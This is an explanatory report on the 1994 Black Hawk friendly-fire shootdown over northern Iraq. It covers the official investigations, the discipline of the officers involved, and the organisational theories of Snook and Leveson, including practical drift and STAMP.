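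He was defending himself at a trial, but his reasoning has some merit, because a symbol at a made-up position could mislead people on the ground. Still, the crew knew for certain that two friendly helicopters had left Zakhu and flown east into the zone. When they removed the symbol because its position was doubtful, they also removed the last visual reminder that the helicopters were there. The data link then passed on a picture with no helicopters in it. About a minute later, the lead pilot made his first call about an unknown contact.

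The "H" came back at 11:23, as soon as the IFF replies did, but the track label did not. The crew had been tracking the helicopters by name half an hour earlier, but during the intercept the enroute controller marked the returns near their position on his display with a symbol meaning "unknown, pending, unevaluated" and tried to identify them by IFF.

None of this shows a malfunction, but it doesn't fully rule out a problem with the equipment, because the accident investigation did not analyze how the design of the AWACS displays might have contributed to the crew's mistakes.

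### The console that did fail

The enroute controller's radar console certainly failed. Technicians found the fault while the AWACS was flying its first orbit. Such faults were fairly common, so the aircraft carried spare positions. The enroute controller, who normally sat between the no-fly-zone controller and the tanker controller, moved to a spare seat directly behind the Senior Director. His supervisor could not see him there, and he was no longer next to the no-fly-zone controller.

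At least one component did fail, but the new seating gave him a working console for the rest of the flight. Leveson's analysis of the shootdown takes up the disputed question of whether the new seating also affected what the controllers told each other.

### What the evidence supports

| Equipment | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters' radar and missiles | Worked | The lead F-15's radar detected the helicopters at 40 nautical miles; both missiles hit |
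| AWACS radar and IFF receivers | Worked, within the limits of terrain | The tapes contain the helicopters' Mode I and II replies |
| Fighter and helicopter radios | No known fault, but incompatible as the crews were using them | Different frequencies; the helicopters could not follow HAVE QUICK transmissions |
| AWACS symbols and attention arrow | Apparently worked as built | The "H" followed the IFF replies; the arrow timed out after 60 seconds; investigators did not analyze the display design |
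| Enroute controller's console | Failed | Technicians found the fault in flight, and he moved to a spare |
| Lead pilot's interrogator | Unexplained | It passed its tests, but he reported no lasting reply |
| Wingman's interrogator | Unexplained | It could not display Mode IV signals from the test set; laboratories found no fault affecting performance |
| Helicopters' transponders | At least one worked in Modes I and II; Mode IV unexplained | The AWACS received replies; the crash destroyed one transponder and damaged the other |

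Neither the Board nor GAO could determine whether the IFF equipment failed, so anyone who uses the shootdown as a pure example of an accident without component failure is assuming that the equipment worked.

Even a hidden fault in the fighters' IFF interrogators would not fully explain the accident. It could explain why the pilots did not receive the friendly replies, but the AWACS was receiving them on working equipment, and nobody told the pilots.

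Investigators identified no equipment failure that they could show had caused the shootdown. But one AWACS console failed, the wingman's interrogator failed part of a test, and nobody has established why the F-15s showed no lasting IFF reply.

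## What did the official investigations find, and who was held responsible?

The Air Force's accident board blamed a chain of events that began at the operation's headquarters and ended in the cockpits of the two F-15s. The military then investigated 14 officers, from the pilots to the general in command. It tried only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. Many of the families concluded that nobody had been held responsible for the 26 deaths.

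### The Board's chain of events

The commander of US Air Forces in Europe appointed the Aircraft Accident Investigation Board on 15 April 1994, the day after the shootdown. An Air Force major general presided, with an Army colonel as his deputy, and the members included an F-15 pilot, an AWACS expert and a Black Hawk pilot. By 27 May the board had 25 volumes of evidence and testimony from 137 witnesses.

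Regulations also required the Board President to give his opinion of the causes. In the text that GAO reprinted, he started with the Combined Task Force, which had not given clear guidance to the organizations under it, so they misunderstood their responsibilities and never fully integrated the helicopters' flights with other air operations. Neither the task force staff nor the air component asked for timely details of the helicopter flights. In practice, other crews could learn where the Black Hawks were only if the AWACS crew relayed the helicopter crews' radio reports.

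The AWACS crew did not routinely do this. The controllers and the Airborne Command Element did not consider the helicopters an integral part of the operation's flying. The Mission Crew Commander had flown only one mission in the previous three months and was not currently qualified under Air Force regulations. The Board President found no evidence that he or three of his colleagues noticed the helicopters' IFF replies.

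In the last errors before the shootdown, the lead F-15 pilot misidentified the helicopters and his wingman failed to speak up. Inconsistent training had left some aircrews with an oversimplified idea of the rules of engagement, and neither F-15 pilot had received recent, adequate training in recognizing aircraft by sight. They did not distinguish the fuel tanks on the Black Hawks' stub wings from the weapons a Hind carries there.

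The Board President also wrote that the lead pilot had acted "within the specified ROE" (rules of engagement). But according to Time magazine, the task force commander testified in 1995 that the pilots had broken the rules, although the details stayed classified. The Air Force had investigated him too, so he had a reason to blame the pilots, but he also knew the rules well. The public evidence doesn't show which general was right.

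### Two breakdowns or 130 mistakes?

The Air Force special task force that had questioned the Board's wrong-code explanation reported to the Secretary of Defense in September 1994. More than 120 people had spent over 30,000 hours on its work. According to GAO, the task force identified two breakdowns in crew performance. The AWACS crew had not built and passed on an accurate picture of the airspace, and the F-15 pilots had misidentified their target. But an official of Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for the AWACS crews, told GAO that the shootdown had involved over 130 separate mistakes.

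These counts are compatible. The task force was mainly asked whether the shootdown was an isolated incident or a sign of a bigger problem, and it concluded that the Air Force had no bigger problem. It therefore named only the two failures that most directly caused the shootdown. The official's count presumably included the earlier failures that led to those two, but GAO doesn't list the 130, so nobody can check how many were separate or how many mattered.

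The short list is the weaker explanation because it doesn't explain why two crews failed at the same time. It also fits badly with the task force's recommendation to retrain and recertify every AWACS crew in the Air Force, which would be a strange response to one crew's mistakes on one day.

Newspapers also simplified the findings. *Human error blamed in US helicopter disaster* (Bellamy, 1994) summarized the Board's report as a series of blunders, all of them human error, even though the chain of events the Board President described began when a headquarters failed to give clear guidance.

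### What GAO added about the pilots

GAO thought the Board had investigated extensively but had left out some evidence about the F-15 pilots. Most importantly, the Board did not mention that the pilots had failed to report the intercept to the Airborne Command Element, although they had read the Airspace Control Order, which required it.

The Board's senior legal advisor told GAO that the Board knew about this duty but did not consider the breach a significant cause, because the Airborne Command Element was already following the intercept by radio. He added that such reports "may not have been common practice" by then. This explanation is only partly convincing. By reporting, the pilots would have told the Airborne Command Element little that was new, but they would also have been asking him for a decision, which he said he had expected them to do. GAO found it hard to predict whether a call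 would have changed the outcome.

The Board also did not know how recently the air component had repeated the rule. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft when the Airborne Command Element on duty told them to "knock off". He had worked out that the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and suspected a trap. The pilots did not answer several of his calls and broke off only after he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. That evening several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player".

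At the next meeting of detachment commanders, the Director of Operations told the F-15 representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at that meeting. Officials said the whole fighter community knew about the episode.

There were other signs of trouble. In late February or early March, the air component had held a safety meeting after near-collisions in the air and unsafe refueling and takeoffs. The task force commander had no F-15 pilot on his staff to help supervise the detachment. He asked the commander of the 17th Air Force for one several times, but the general said he could not spare anyone.

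Several officials also thought the pilots had been in a hurry to shoot. The task force commander blamed a rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown and all the fighter shootdowns in Bosnia. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and he argued that the F-15 pilots would have lost their chance if they had involved the chain of command.

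The timing fits his theory, since the lead pilot fired about ten minutes after entering the zone, just as the F-16s could have begun to arrive. But the timing would also fit if neither pilot had thought about the F-16s, and GAO reports no statement by either pilot that he had.

The evidence that the pilots acted hastily is stronger than the evidence of why they did. The task force commander and the Director of Operations, who both criticized the pilots to GAO, had been under investigation themselves. But the F-15 squadron's operations officer, who had less reason to shift blame onto the pilots, also said they had acted too hastily and should have asked more questions. The Board's senior legal advisor called the pilots' attitude unnecessarily aggressive. The lead pilot's fear of ground fire and terrain could explain why he looked at the helicopters so briefly, but not why he fired on them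 two minutes later, since he agreed that they were not behaving in a hostile way.

GAO concluded that this evidence might have raised more questions about the pilots and the Airborne Command Element in the disciplinary cases that followed. It also said the evidence would not have changed the Board President's conclusion about the causes, and the Department of Defense agreed.

### Fourteen officers

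The Air Force split the disciplinary cases between two commands, which worked very differently.

Air Combat Command handled the cases of seven officers connected with the AWACS and brought in people from outside their command. The inquiry team took new testimony, flew in an AWACS and watched simulated missions. It charged five officers with dereliction of duty, and 48 witnesses testified at the pretrial hearing.

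US Air Forces in Europe handled the cases of the two pilots and five senior officers of the operation. Its inquiry officer commanded the wing that included the pilots' squadron. He took no testimony and relied on interviews by the Board, which did not know about the recent instruction to the F-15 pilots. The commander of the 17th Air Force appointed him, and the holder of that post had turned down the request for an F-15 staff officer.

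The inquiry officer charged two senior officers with dereliction, but the command dismissed those charges. He also charged the wingman with dereliction and negligent homicide. He did not charge the lead pilot, who had identified the helicopters and fired first.

At the wingman's hearing, the government called only one witness, the lead pilot. He testified under immunity, which stopped prosecutors from using that testimony against him but left them free to charge him on other evidence. The case depended on whether the lead pilot had announced the attack before or after the wingman's ambiguous "tally two". The investigating officer reasoned that if the lead pilot had announced it first, he had already relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. The officer thought this more likely, partly because the wingman had said so consistently, starting with an account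 he taped in his cockpit about 45 minutes after the shootdown. The officer recommended dismissal, and the Air Force dropped the charges.

The Board had taken the opposite view, that the wingman's reply reasonably led the lead pilot to think he had confirmation. Each account excuses one of the pilots. But if the investigating officer was right, the lead pilot decided to fire without waiting for the confirmation he had asked for, and nobody prosecuted him for that.

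The inquiry officer rejected negligent homicide charges against AWACS crew members because he considered the pilots' misidentification an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". That reasoning is hard to accept as an account of the accident, though it may be sound criminal law. The AWACS crew was there partly to identify unknown aircraft, so a fighter pilot's misidentification was one of the main things it should have foreseen.

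Only the Senior Director, Captain Jim Wang, went to trial. The Los Angeles Times's *Radar Officer Acquitted in Downing of 2 Copters* (1995) reported that prosecutors accused him of failing to warn the pilots, supervise two of his crew and maintain an accurate tactical picture. He faced up to nine months in prison. Prosecutors used replays to argue that symbols on the AWACS screens had marked the helicopters as friendly. He testified that he had seen only brown dots, not the green ones that would have marked friendly aircraft. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* (1995), radar operators from the crew supported him, and his lawyer called him a scapegoat for a failure of the whole system.

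Ten officers acquitted him on 20 June 1995 after less than five hours. The verdict means that the prosecution had not proved its case, but it does not establish that the screens were blank. The replays and the return of the "H" to his own screen are still evidence against his account.

In August, six days after a House hearing on the shootdown, Air Force Chief of Staff Fogleman reported on his own review. He told his officers that the lack of a conviction "should not end the inquiry", because Air Force standards demand more than obeying the law (Fogleman, 1995). He mainly objected that several officers' performance reports did not show their failure to meet those standards. He put critical evaluations in seven officers' records and imposed further measures on five of them.

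| Officer | Outcome before August 1995 | Chief of Staff's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead F-15 pilot | Reprimand; moved to noncombat flying | Critical evaluation; barred from flying duty for three years |
| Wingman | Charges dropped; reprimand; moved to a nonflying staff post | Critical evaluation; barred from flying duty for three years |
| AWACS Senior Director | Acquitted | Critical evaluation; barred from controlling aircraft for at least three years |
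| Enroute controller | Charge dismissed; reprimand | Critical evaluation; barred from controlling aircraft for at least three years |
| No-fly-zone controller | Charge dismissed; reprimand | Critical evaluation, with advice to keep him from controlling aircraft for at least three years |
| Mission Crew Commander | Charge dismissed; reprimand | None |
| Airborne Command Element | Charge dismissed; reprimand | None |
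| AWACS squadron commander | Retired without the promotion for which the Air Force had selected him | None |
| Mission Director | Judged blameless | None |
| Task force commander | Admonition; moved to a post without command | Critical evaluation |
| Air component commander | Admonition | Critical evaluation |
| Task force director of plans and policy | Letter of counseling; loss of a medal | None |
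| Director of Operations | No action | None |
| Task force intelligence officer | No action | None |

The Los Angeles Times called the measures career-ending in *Air Force Chief Defends Way Iraq Incident Handled* (1995), and the wingman eventually retired one rank lower, as a major. The Air Force's senior lawyer denied that public anger had driven the review, but a retired Marine general who had been the Corps' top lawyer said pressure had forced it. The timing supports the Marine general, although the Chief of Staff's superiors had ordered the review before the hearing.

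### The families' case

Joan Piper's daughter Laura, a 25-year-old Air Force lieutenant, died in one of the helicopters. Piper's book *A Chain of Events* (2000) accuses the Air Force of mishandling the investigation and uses the phrase "government cover-up" in its subtitle. The main title repeats the Board President's phrase for the causes of the accident.

Some of the families' anger was about the lead pilot's new assignment. Soon after the acquittal, the Air Force announced that he would teach fighter fundamentals at a base in Mississippi. Piper told Time that the lead pilot should not be a role model for young pilots. Other relatives wanted the pilots and the AWACS crew in prison.

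GAO's findings support much of the families' complaint. The families had asked about F-15 discipline and the rush to shoot, which the Board's report omitted, and GAO found both questions relevant. The contrast between the two disciplinary inquiries also gives the families reason to think that the Air Force examined the AWACS crew more closely than it did the pilots.

The charge of a cover-up is harder to support. GAO had access to the Board's members, advisers and documents, and it found no sign that commanders had improperly influenced the Board. The Board also collected much of the evidence that GAO later used to criticize it, which suggests the Board wasn't trying to hide that evidence.

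GAO could not give the same assurance about the disciplinary cases, because the Department of Defense would not let it interview the officers who had run them. It found no evidence of improper influence in those cases either. In the AWACS case, six officials had at least denied improper influence in formal statements during the Senior Director's trial, but the three officials who handled the cases of the pilots and senior officers gave no such statements. GAO also did not judge whether the penalties were appropriate, which was the families' main question.

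### Does indiscipline count against a system explanation?

Snook, an Army officer who studied organizations, and Leveson both explain the shootdown by how the whole operation worked. But the F-15 pilots broke a written rule that the Director of Operations had repeated about a week earlier, which was a component failure if a person counts as a component. The claim in the publisher's description of Snook's book that "no culprit emerged" after almost two years of investigation is therefore too strong.

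A near miss over southern Iraq also suggests that individual judgment mattered. Navy pilots there had permission to fire on an unidentified aircraft but held back because their own observations did not match the AWACS information. The aircraft turned out to be a Sudanese airliner. But the Los Angeles Times, which reported the incident in *‘Multiple Errors’ Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy*, also said that the southern zone had stricter rules for firing, so the pilots' restraint may have come from those rules rather than from greater care of their own.

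The F-15 pilots' indiscipline explains why they left so little time for anyone to correct them, but not why they did not know that Black Hawks were in the zone, why the AWACS crew did not warn them, or why the helicopter crews could not hear them. More disciplined pilots might well have avoided the shootdown that morning, but they would still have been looking for enemy aircraft in airspace where friendly helicopters flew unannounced.

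The indiscipline also had causes outside the cockpit. Commanders knew about it and held a meeting, but failed to get the staff officer who might have helped. The evidence therefore fits a system explanation, provided that maintaining discipline counts as part of the organization's job. That explanation does not clear the two pilots, who had a fair chance to avoid the mistake even if the organization made it likely. They could have asked the Airborne Command Element or made another pass.

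### What the military changed

The first corrections came within a day. The table pairs each of the main corrections GAO lists with the weakness it seems meant to address.

| Change | Link it repaired |
|---|---|
| Black Hawk flight times in the Air Tasking Order | Fighter pilots could not tell when helicopters would be in the zone |
| Tighter rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters | Pilots fired after one brief look each |
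| Radios that let helicopter and fighter crews talk | The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters |
| Spoken confirmation of a working Mode IV before entry | Nobody had confirmed that the encrypted IFF worked |
| White stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades | The helicopters were hard to recognize from above |
| Clearer AWACS responsibilities | Controllers did not know what support they owed the helicopters |
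| A colonel with no other job as air component commander | The previous commander also led two wings |
| An F-15 pilot on the task force staff | Weak supervision of the F-15 detachment |
| Recertification of all AWACS crews by October 1994 | The Mission Crew Commander was not currently qualified |
| More AWACS crews (from 28 to 40 by August 1996) and less time away | Heavy demands on too few crews |
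| New computer-based recognition training | The pilots had no recent, adequate training in telling helicopters apart |
| Regular oversight of all joint task forces | Headquarters had let guidance and coordination decay |

Most of these changes would have been useful whoever was flying. The first is the most revealing, since commanders ordered the times added within a day of the shootdown, even though planners had left them out because the helicopters' schedule was uncertain.

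Some problems remained unresolved. GAO's list includes no change to the AWACS displays, and the cause of the missing IFF replies was unknown, so nobody could fix it. In October 1995, a second team from the European Command assessed the operation and made 166 further recommendations, four times as many as the first team made in the weeks after the shootdown.

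## How does Scott Snook explain the shootdown?

The official findings list who made which mistakes. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook tries to explain why so many trained people made them on the same morning. He was a US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behavior, and had been a victim of friendly fire himself. He maps the accident's causes and devotes a chapter to each of three questions: why the F-15 pilots misidentified the Black Hawks, why the AWACS crew did not intervene, and why the task force had not integrated the helicopters into its operations. His answers concern individuals, a group and an organization, respectively. He then proposes a theory, practical drift, to connect the three.

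### Why did the pilots see Hinds?

Snook divides the misidentification into what the pilots saw, what they expected to see and what they wanted to see.

The pilots' view of the helicopters was ambiguous. Each pilot had only a few seconds, and extra fuel tanks on the Black Hawks' stub wings, where a Hind carries weapons, changed their usual outline. According to Leveson and colleagues, none of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training showed these tanks. The Army had taken and supplied the photographs, which showed helicopters from the ground, as soldiers usually see them, rather than from above, as fighter pilots do.

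The Air Force trained its pilots to identify aircraft from quick looks, using "beer shots", blurry pictures that resemble an aircraft glimpsed at high speed. But the F-15 pilots had very little practice with Army helicopters, which they rarely met because the two fly at different heights. They had learned to recognize a Black Hawk from below and without fuel tanks fitted, but now had to identify one with tanks while looking down at it.

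People tend to interpret an ambiguous sight as whatever they expect, and these pilots expected no friendly helicopters. They thought they were the first aircraft in the zone, nobody had mentioned Black Hawks, the AWACS crew had at first reported nothing at that position, and they had seen no lasting IFF reply. The first three of these all came from other people's silence about the Black Hawks, though the lead pilot could easily have taken all four as separate reasons to think the helicopters were Iraqi. Silence is good evidence only if those people would have mentioned a friendly aircraft, and on 14 April they failed to mention the Black Hawks.

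The visual pass should have been an independent check, but a pilot who already believes there are no friendly helicopters in the area may use it mainly to decide which enemy helicopter he is looking at.

Snook's argument about what the pilots wanted is harder to test. According to Leveson and colleagues, he argues that the intercept gave peacetime pilots a rare chance of combat. Hoping for an enemy and expecting one would both lead a pilot to mistake a Black Hawk for a Hind, so the misidentification can't show which influence was stronger. The pilots' haste afterward is better evidence of desire, because expectation doesn't explain why they left their superiors so little time to respond.

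### Why did nobody on the AWACS step in?

Snook calls the AWACS crew a weak team. The crew was newly formed, was flying its first mission in the theater, and had prepared with one incomplete simulator session. Instructors flew with the crew to make up for its inexperience, but they did not step in either. Their presence may even have done harm, because a new controller could reasonably assume that an instructor would speak up if something was wrong, while an instructor could assume all was well because nobody had asked for help.

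Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. When several people could act, each feels less obliged to, and the group may do nothing. At least five officers on the AWACS could have warned the fighter pilots: the two controllers, the Senior Director, the Mission Crew Commander and the Airborne Command Element.

Their statements to the accident board fit this explanation. The online encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* reports that when investigators asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, the Mission Crew Commander said he didn't know and the Senior Director replied, "No one is responsible." When they asked the Airborne Command Element what he had done after the pilots reported two Hinds, he said, "I did nothing." Yet the duty was formally clear, since GAO states that the AWACS was there to provide threat warning and control for the operation's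 aircraft, including the Black Hawks.

These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because officers who might face charges had a good reason to say that the job belonged to nobody. The answers also fit a simpler explanation, that the crew had never received clear instructions about helicopters. People who know they share a duty can still leave it to each other, but this crew seems not to have known who had the duty.

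Diffusion of responsibility usually explains why people who have noticed an emergency fail to act. The Board found no evidence that the Mission Crew Commander and three of his colleagues had noticed the helicopters' IFF replies. Snook's explanation therefore better explains why nobody was watching for the helicopters than why anyone who had seen them kept quiet.

Snook ends his chapter on the crew with the "fallacy of social redundancy". Engineers often install a spare part in case the main one fails, and organizations use extra people in a similar way. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, applies the idea to Apache attack helicopters, whose two-pilot crews may benefit from redundancy when enemy troops are hard to recognize. But a person may watch less carefully when a colleague is watching too, whereas a pump's performance doesn't change when a spare is installed beside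 it. The two F-15 pilots had this weakness. The lead pilot relied on his wingman to object to a wrong identification, and the wingman carried on with an attack on helicopters he had not identified.

### Why did the helicopters fly outside the main plan?

At the organizational level, Snook uses the ideas of differentiation, which is dividing work among specialized units, and integration, which is joining the results back together. The more an organization divides its work, the more it has to do to join the results.

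The division made sense for both services. The Air Force had to plan a day ahead because its fighters, tankers and radar aircraft depended on one another's timing. The Army detachment flew wherever the Military Coordination Center needed it that day, so it could not plan the same way. Each service also trained and equipped its crews for its own work. Because of this division, fighter pilots even had to learn from recognition photographs that the Army had taken from a soldier's viewpoint.

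The task force did much less to coordinate the helicopters with the fighters. Its schedules included too little information about the Black Hawks, and it no longer had a coordinating officer. That left the AWACS crew as the last people who could connect the two groups, and they didn't think this was their job.

Snook's three answers depend on each other. The organization left a gap in coordination, a new and poorly prepared crew failed to fill it, and two pilots then interpreted an ambiguous sight based on the false picture of the situation that resulted. These answers do not explain how an operation with detailed written rules got into that condition, or why it ran for three years without a major accident.

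### What is practical drift?

Snook defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His model has two dimensions and follows an organization over time.

One dimension is coupling, or how strongly the parts of an organization depend on each other. In a tightly coupled organization, a decision in one unit directly affects another, and there is little slack to absorb a mistake. In a loosely coupled one, units affect each other weakly, slowly or rarely.

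The other dimension is whether people follow the common rules or do whatever suits the task in front of them. Snook calls these rule-based and task-based "logics of action", and people switch between them depending on the situation.

Combining the two dimensions gives four states. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, a column in a trade magazine on workplace safety, and Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, an undergraduate thesis in psychology, describe them in much the same way:

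| State | Coupling | People go by | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Rules | Stable |
| Engineered | Loose | Rules | Unstable |
| Applied | Loose | The local task | Stable |
| Failed | Tight | The local task | Unstable |

A state is stable when the way people act suits how tightly their units are coupled. Strict common rules suit units that depend on each other from minute to minute, and local judgment suits units that rarely affect each other.

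An organization starts in the Designed state, on paper. Planners imagine the worst case, in which every unit depends on the others, and write detailed rules for it. They also tend to write too many rules, because nobody wants to be blamed for an accident that a missing rule might have prevented.

When the work begins, the organization enters the Engineered state. People follow the rules, but the worst case hardly ever happens and many required steps seem pointless. As people gain experience, they learn which steps they can skip, and the organization moves into the Applied state. Practical drift happens during this move.

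The Applied state can last for years because the shortcuts work, and each day without an incident makes it harder to persuade anyone that the original rule matters. Newcomers also ask their colleagues how to do the job instead of looking it up. This would have had an especially strong effect in Provide Comfort because its rotations were short.

As ISHN explains, people in the Applied state know they have changed their own practice but assume everyone outside their group still follows the original rules. This assumption does little harm while the groups rarely affect each other. When an unusual event suddenly makes them interdependent, each group acts on a false idea of what the others are doing. The organization is then in the Failed state, where an accident is most likely.

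After an accident, managers usually tighten the rules, which returns the organization to a new version of the Designed state. Snook thinks this can make the next round worse, because stricter rules fit everyday work even less well and give people more reason to drift from them.

### Three practices that made sense locally

The Black Hawk crews kept using the Mode I code meant for outside the no-fly zone after they crossed the border. This saved them a step and caused no obvious problem, because the AWACS crew could still track them. The Senior Director's "H" on 14 April even depended on their using the outside code. But a fighter pilot checking for the inside code would have seen no reply from a friendly helicopter.

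This is a weaker example of drift than it first seems. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that nobody had ever said the code was wrong. If they never knew the rule, they did not drift from it, and the failure was that nobody had taught it to them. The code may also have made no difference that day, given the interrogator settings the lead F-15 pilot described.

The Black Hawks also entered the zone before the fighters had searched it. Waiting for the fighters each time would have delayed the Army crews' deliveries of people and supplies. Their official exception to waiting made sense for trips to Zakhu, which is only a short way into the zone. But flying on to Irbil took them much deeper, into airspace that the fighter pilots were about to search for enemies.

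This practice probably did the most damage. Someone in authority had approved it, but it was dangerous because nobody told the people who relied on the original rule. The fighter pilots wrongly assumed that the rule still held, as Snook's theory predicts, so they treated any aircraft ahead of them as suspicious.

Finally, the Black Hawks stayed with the enroute controller and on his radio frequency instead of moving to the no-fly-zone controller. The helicopters often landed or disappeared behind mountains, and on the enroute frequency their crews could at least talk to the AWACS. This was reasonable for a short trip to Zakhu, and it spared both crews a handover they would soon have to reverse.

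Once the fighters arrived, the arrangement made one controller responsible for them and another for the helicopters they were approaching. The no-fly-zone controller knew about the helicopters and was listening to both frequencies, but the arrangement gave him less reason to think of the helicopters as his responsibility. Together with the incompatible radios, it also kept the helicopter crews from hearing the fighter pilots.

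In Snook's terms, the operation moved from the Applied state to the Failed state when the F-15s entered the zone while the helicopters were flying toward Irbil. The F-15 pilots needed the helicopters to follow the rules, or somebody to tell them about the exceptions.

It is less clear that this was the rare event the theory requires. The helicopter pilots' complaints of October 1993 suggest that the two groups had been meeting in the air for at least six months, and other safeguards had presumably prevented an attack. 14 April was unusual because all the remaining safeguards failed during the same few minutes.

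### A normal accident in a highly reliable organization?

Snook concludes that the shootdown was "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". This combines two theories that are usually rivals.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes his argument that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex, which means that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and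 part of the core melted.

High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Its supporters studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited the low number of accidents to a shared commitment to safety, a culture of reliability, learning from accidents and near misses, and plenty of redundancy.

Snook concludes that an organization can have an excellent record and still produce a disaster through ordinary behavior. According to the publisher's summary of his book, the shootdown happened "because, or perhaps in spite of" people behaving as theory predicts.

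The operation's three years without a major accident support calling it "highly reliable", at least on the surface. But Dulac and colleagues criticize definitions of high reliability based on how often an organization could have had a catastrophe but didn't, because almost any surviving organization would qualify. They prefer accident rates for comparable activities. One major accident in about 50,000 hours is hard to interpret without such a comparison. The operation also learned too little from near misses, since the helicopter crews got suitable radios only after the shootdown.

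Whether the shootdown was "normal" depends on what the word means. For Perrow, a normal accident is one that a system's structure makes inevitable. The final minutes over Iraq were confusing, but they were not tightly coupled in his sense, because the pilots had slack, which they gave up by firing when they did. The Mission Director estimated that the fighters even had time to leave, refuel and come back.

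Snook seems to be making a milder claim, that the people involved behaved normally. Part of his last chapter is headed "Normal Behavior, Abnormal Outcome". This claim is easier to defend because most of them did what their colleagues usually did, although the F-15 pilots also broke a rule that their superiors had recently repeated.

This milder claim does not imply that the shootdown was unavoidable. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered redundancy the only engineering solution. Designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The task force could have done something similar by keeping the helicopters near Zakhu until the fighters had finished their search, or by making every fighter pilot wait for the AWACS crew to account for the helicopters.

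### How does drift differ from the normalization of deviance?

Practical drift resembles an older idea, the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after previous flights. Each time, they analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable, and began their next decision from this new idea of what was normal.

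In both theories, people move away from an original standard in small steps, each success makes the next step easier, and no one has to be reckless. The theories differ in what people know and where the danger comes from. The shuttle engineers knew about the damage and formally accepted it, but they misjudged how much the seals could take. In Snook's theory, each group may judge its own situation correctly, and the danger comes from other groups that still rely on the abandoned rule.

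The Black Hawks' early entry shares features with both Vaughan's case and Snook's. The organization approved the departure from the rule, as in Vaughan's case, but the approval was reasonable for the group that received it and dangerous for a group that never heard about it, as in Snook's. A more careful review of the helicopters' flights to Zakhu might well have found them safe, so prevention also required someone to ask what the fighter pilots believed.

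### Can anyone recognize drift before an accident?

People in the Applied state have little reason to notice drift, since their work is going well. An outsider could find it by comparing what people do with the written rules. That would have been fairly easy in this operation, because the AWACS received the helicopters' outside code whenever it tracked them in the zone, and their early entries into the zone were official.

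The drift was partly visible before the shootdown. The helicopter pilots had complained about the fighters' radar six months earlier. About a week before the shootdown, the Director of Operations learned that F-15 pilots had been slow to obey the Airborne Command Element, and he repeated the rule. But each warning concerned one group's behavior, and nobody seems to have connected them.

These warnings are easier to pick out now than they were in early 1994, when an inspector would also have found many harmless departures from the rules. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a page of course material on safety, procedures for complex work are always incomplete, and people sometimes have to deviate from them. The inspector therefore could not have identified the dangerous deviations from a list alone. He would have needed to find out who else was relying on each rule.

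There is little evidence about practical drift from outside accident investigations. In 2014 Bisbey found a lack of direct, empirical research on it and wrote that everything known about it had come from studying accidents afterward. This is a serious weakness, because investigators look for drift in organizations that have had a disaster and usually find it. If organizations without disasters drift just as much, drift is a poor predictor of accidents, even if it helps to explain some of them.

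Bisbey tried to make the theory testable. In her model, a poor fit between procedures and daily work can lead people to break rules in harmful ways, depending on how well the team coordinates, whether its members understand the task and each other's roles in the same way, and whether they share an accurate picture of the situation. Researchers could measure all of these before an accident. But she based the model on a literature review and did not test it on working teams.

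Such tests seem possible. In *Safety in large-scale socio-technological systems*, Bakx used four empirical studies of high-tech military systems to develop practical guidelines for assessing safety in real settings. A direct test of Snook's theory would follow many units over several years and record where their practice departed from the rules and which other units relied on those rules. It would then check whether the units with the most dangerous mismatches had more accidents or near misses. Serious accidents are rare, so most of the data would have to come from near misses.

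The theory also predicts that tighter rules will lead to more drift. Provide Comfort gives a weak hint of this. The military tightened many procedures after the shootdown, but the October 1995 assessment team made far more recommendations than the first team had. Practice may have drifted again, or the second team may have looked harder.

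## How does Nancy Leveson explain the shootdown?

Snook describes how practice slowly separates from written procedure. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks what should have kept such changes safe and why it did not. She uses her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process), to explain accidents as the result of inadequate control of safety rather than a chain of failures. Leveson and colleagues applied it to the shootdown in their short 2002 paper, and a chapter of her book covers the case in much more detail.

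### What is wrong with a chain of events?

Like most accident investigators, the Board explained the shootdown as a chain of events. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson objects that the investigator chooses which events to include, how to link them and how far back to go.

Leveson uses the example of an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to take an approach named Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer, which was the code for a different radio beacon. The aircraft turned toward the mountains. She lists seven ways to explain the link between the request and the entry, including the crew's haste, a chart that did not match the computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each fully accounts for the sequence, so the choice may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.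 Investigators who want someone to blame often stop at the first suitable person.

She also objects that these chains usually consist of failures, although some accidents involve none. The software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander registered a landing that had not happened and shut down the descent engines. According to Leveson, every component met its requirements, and the error was in the design of the system as a whole.

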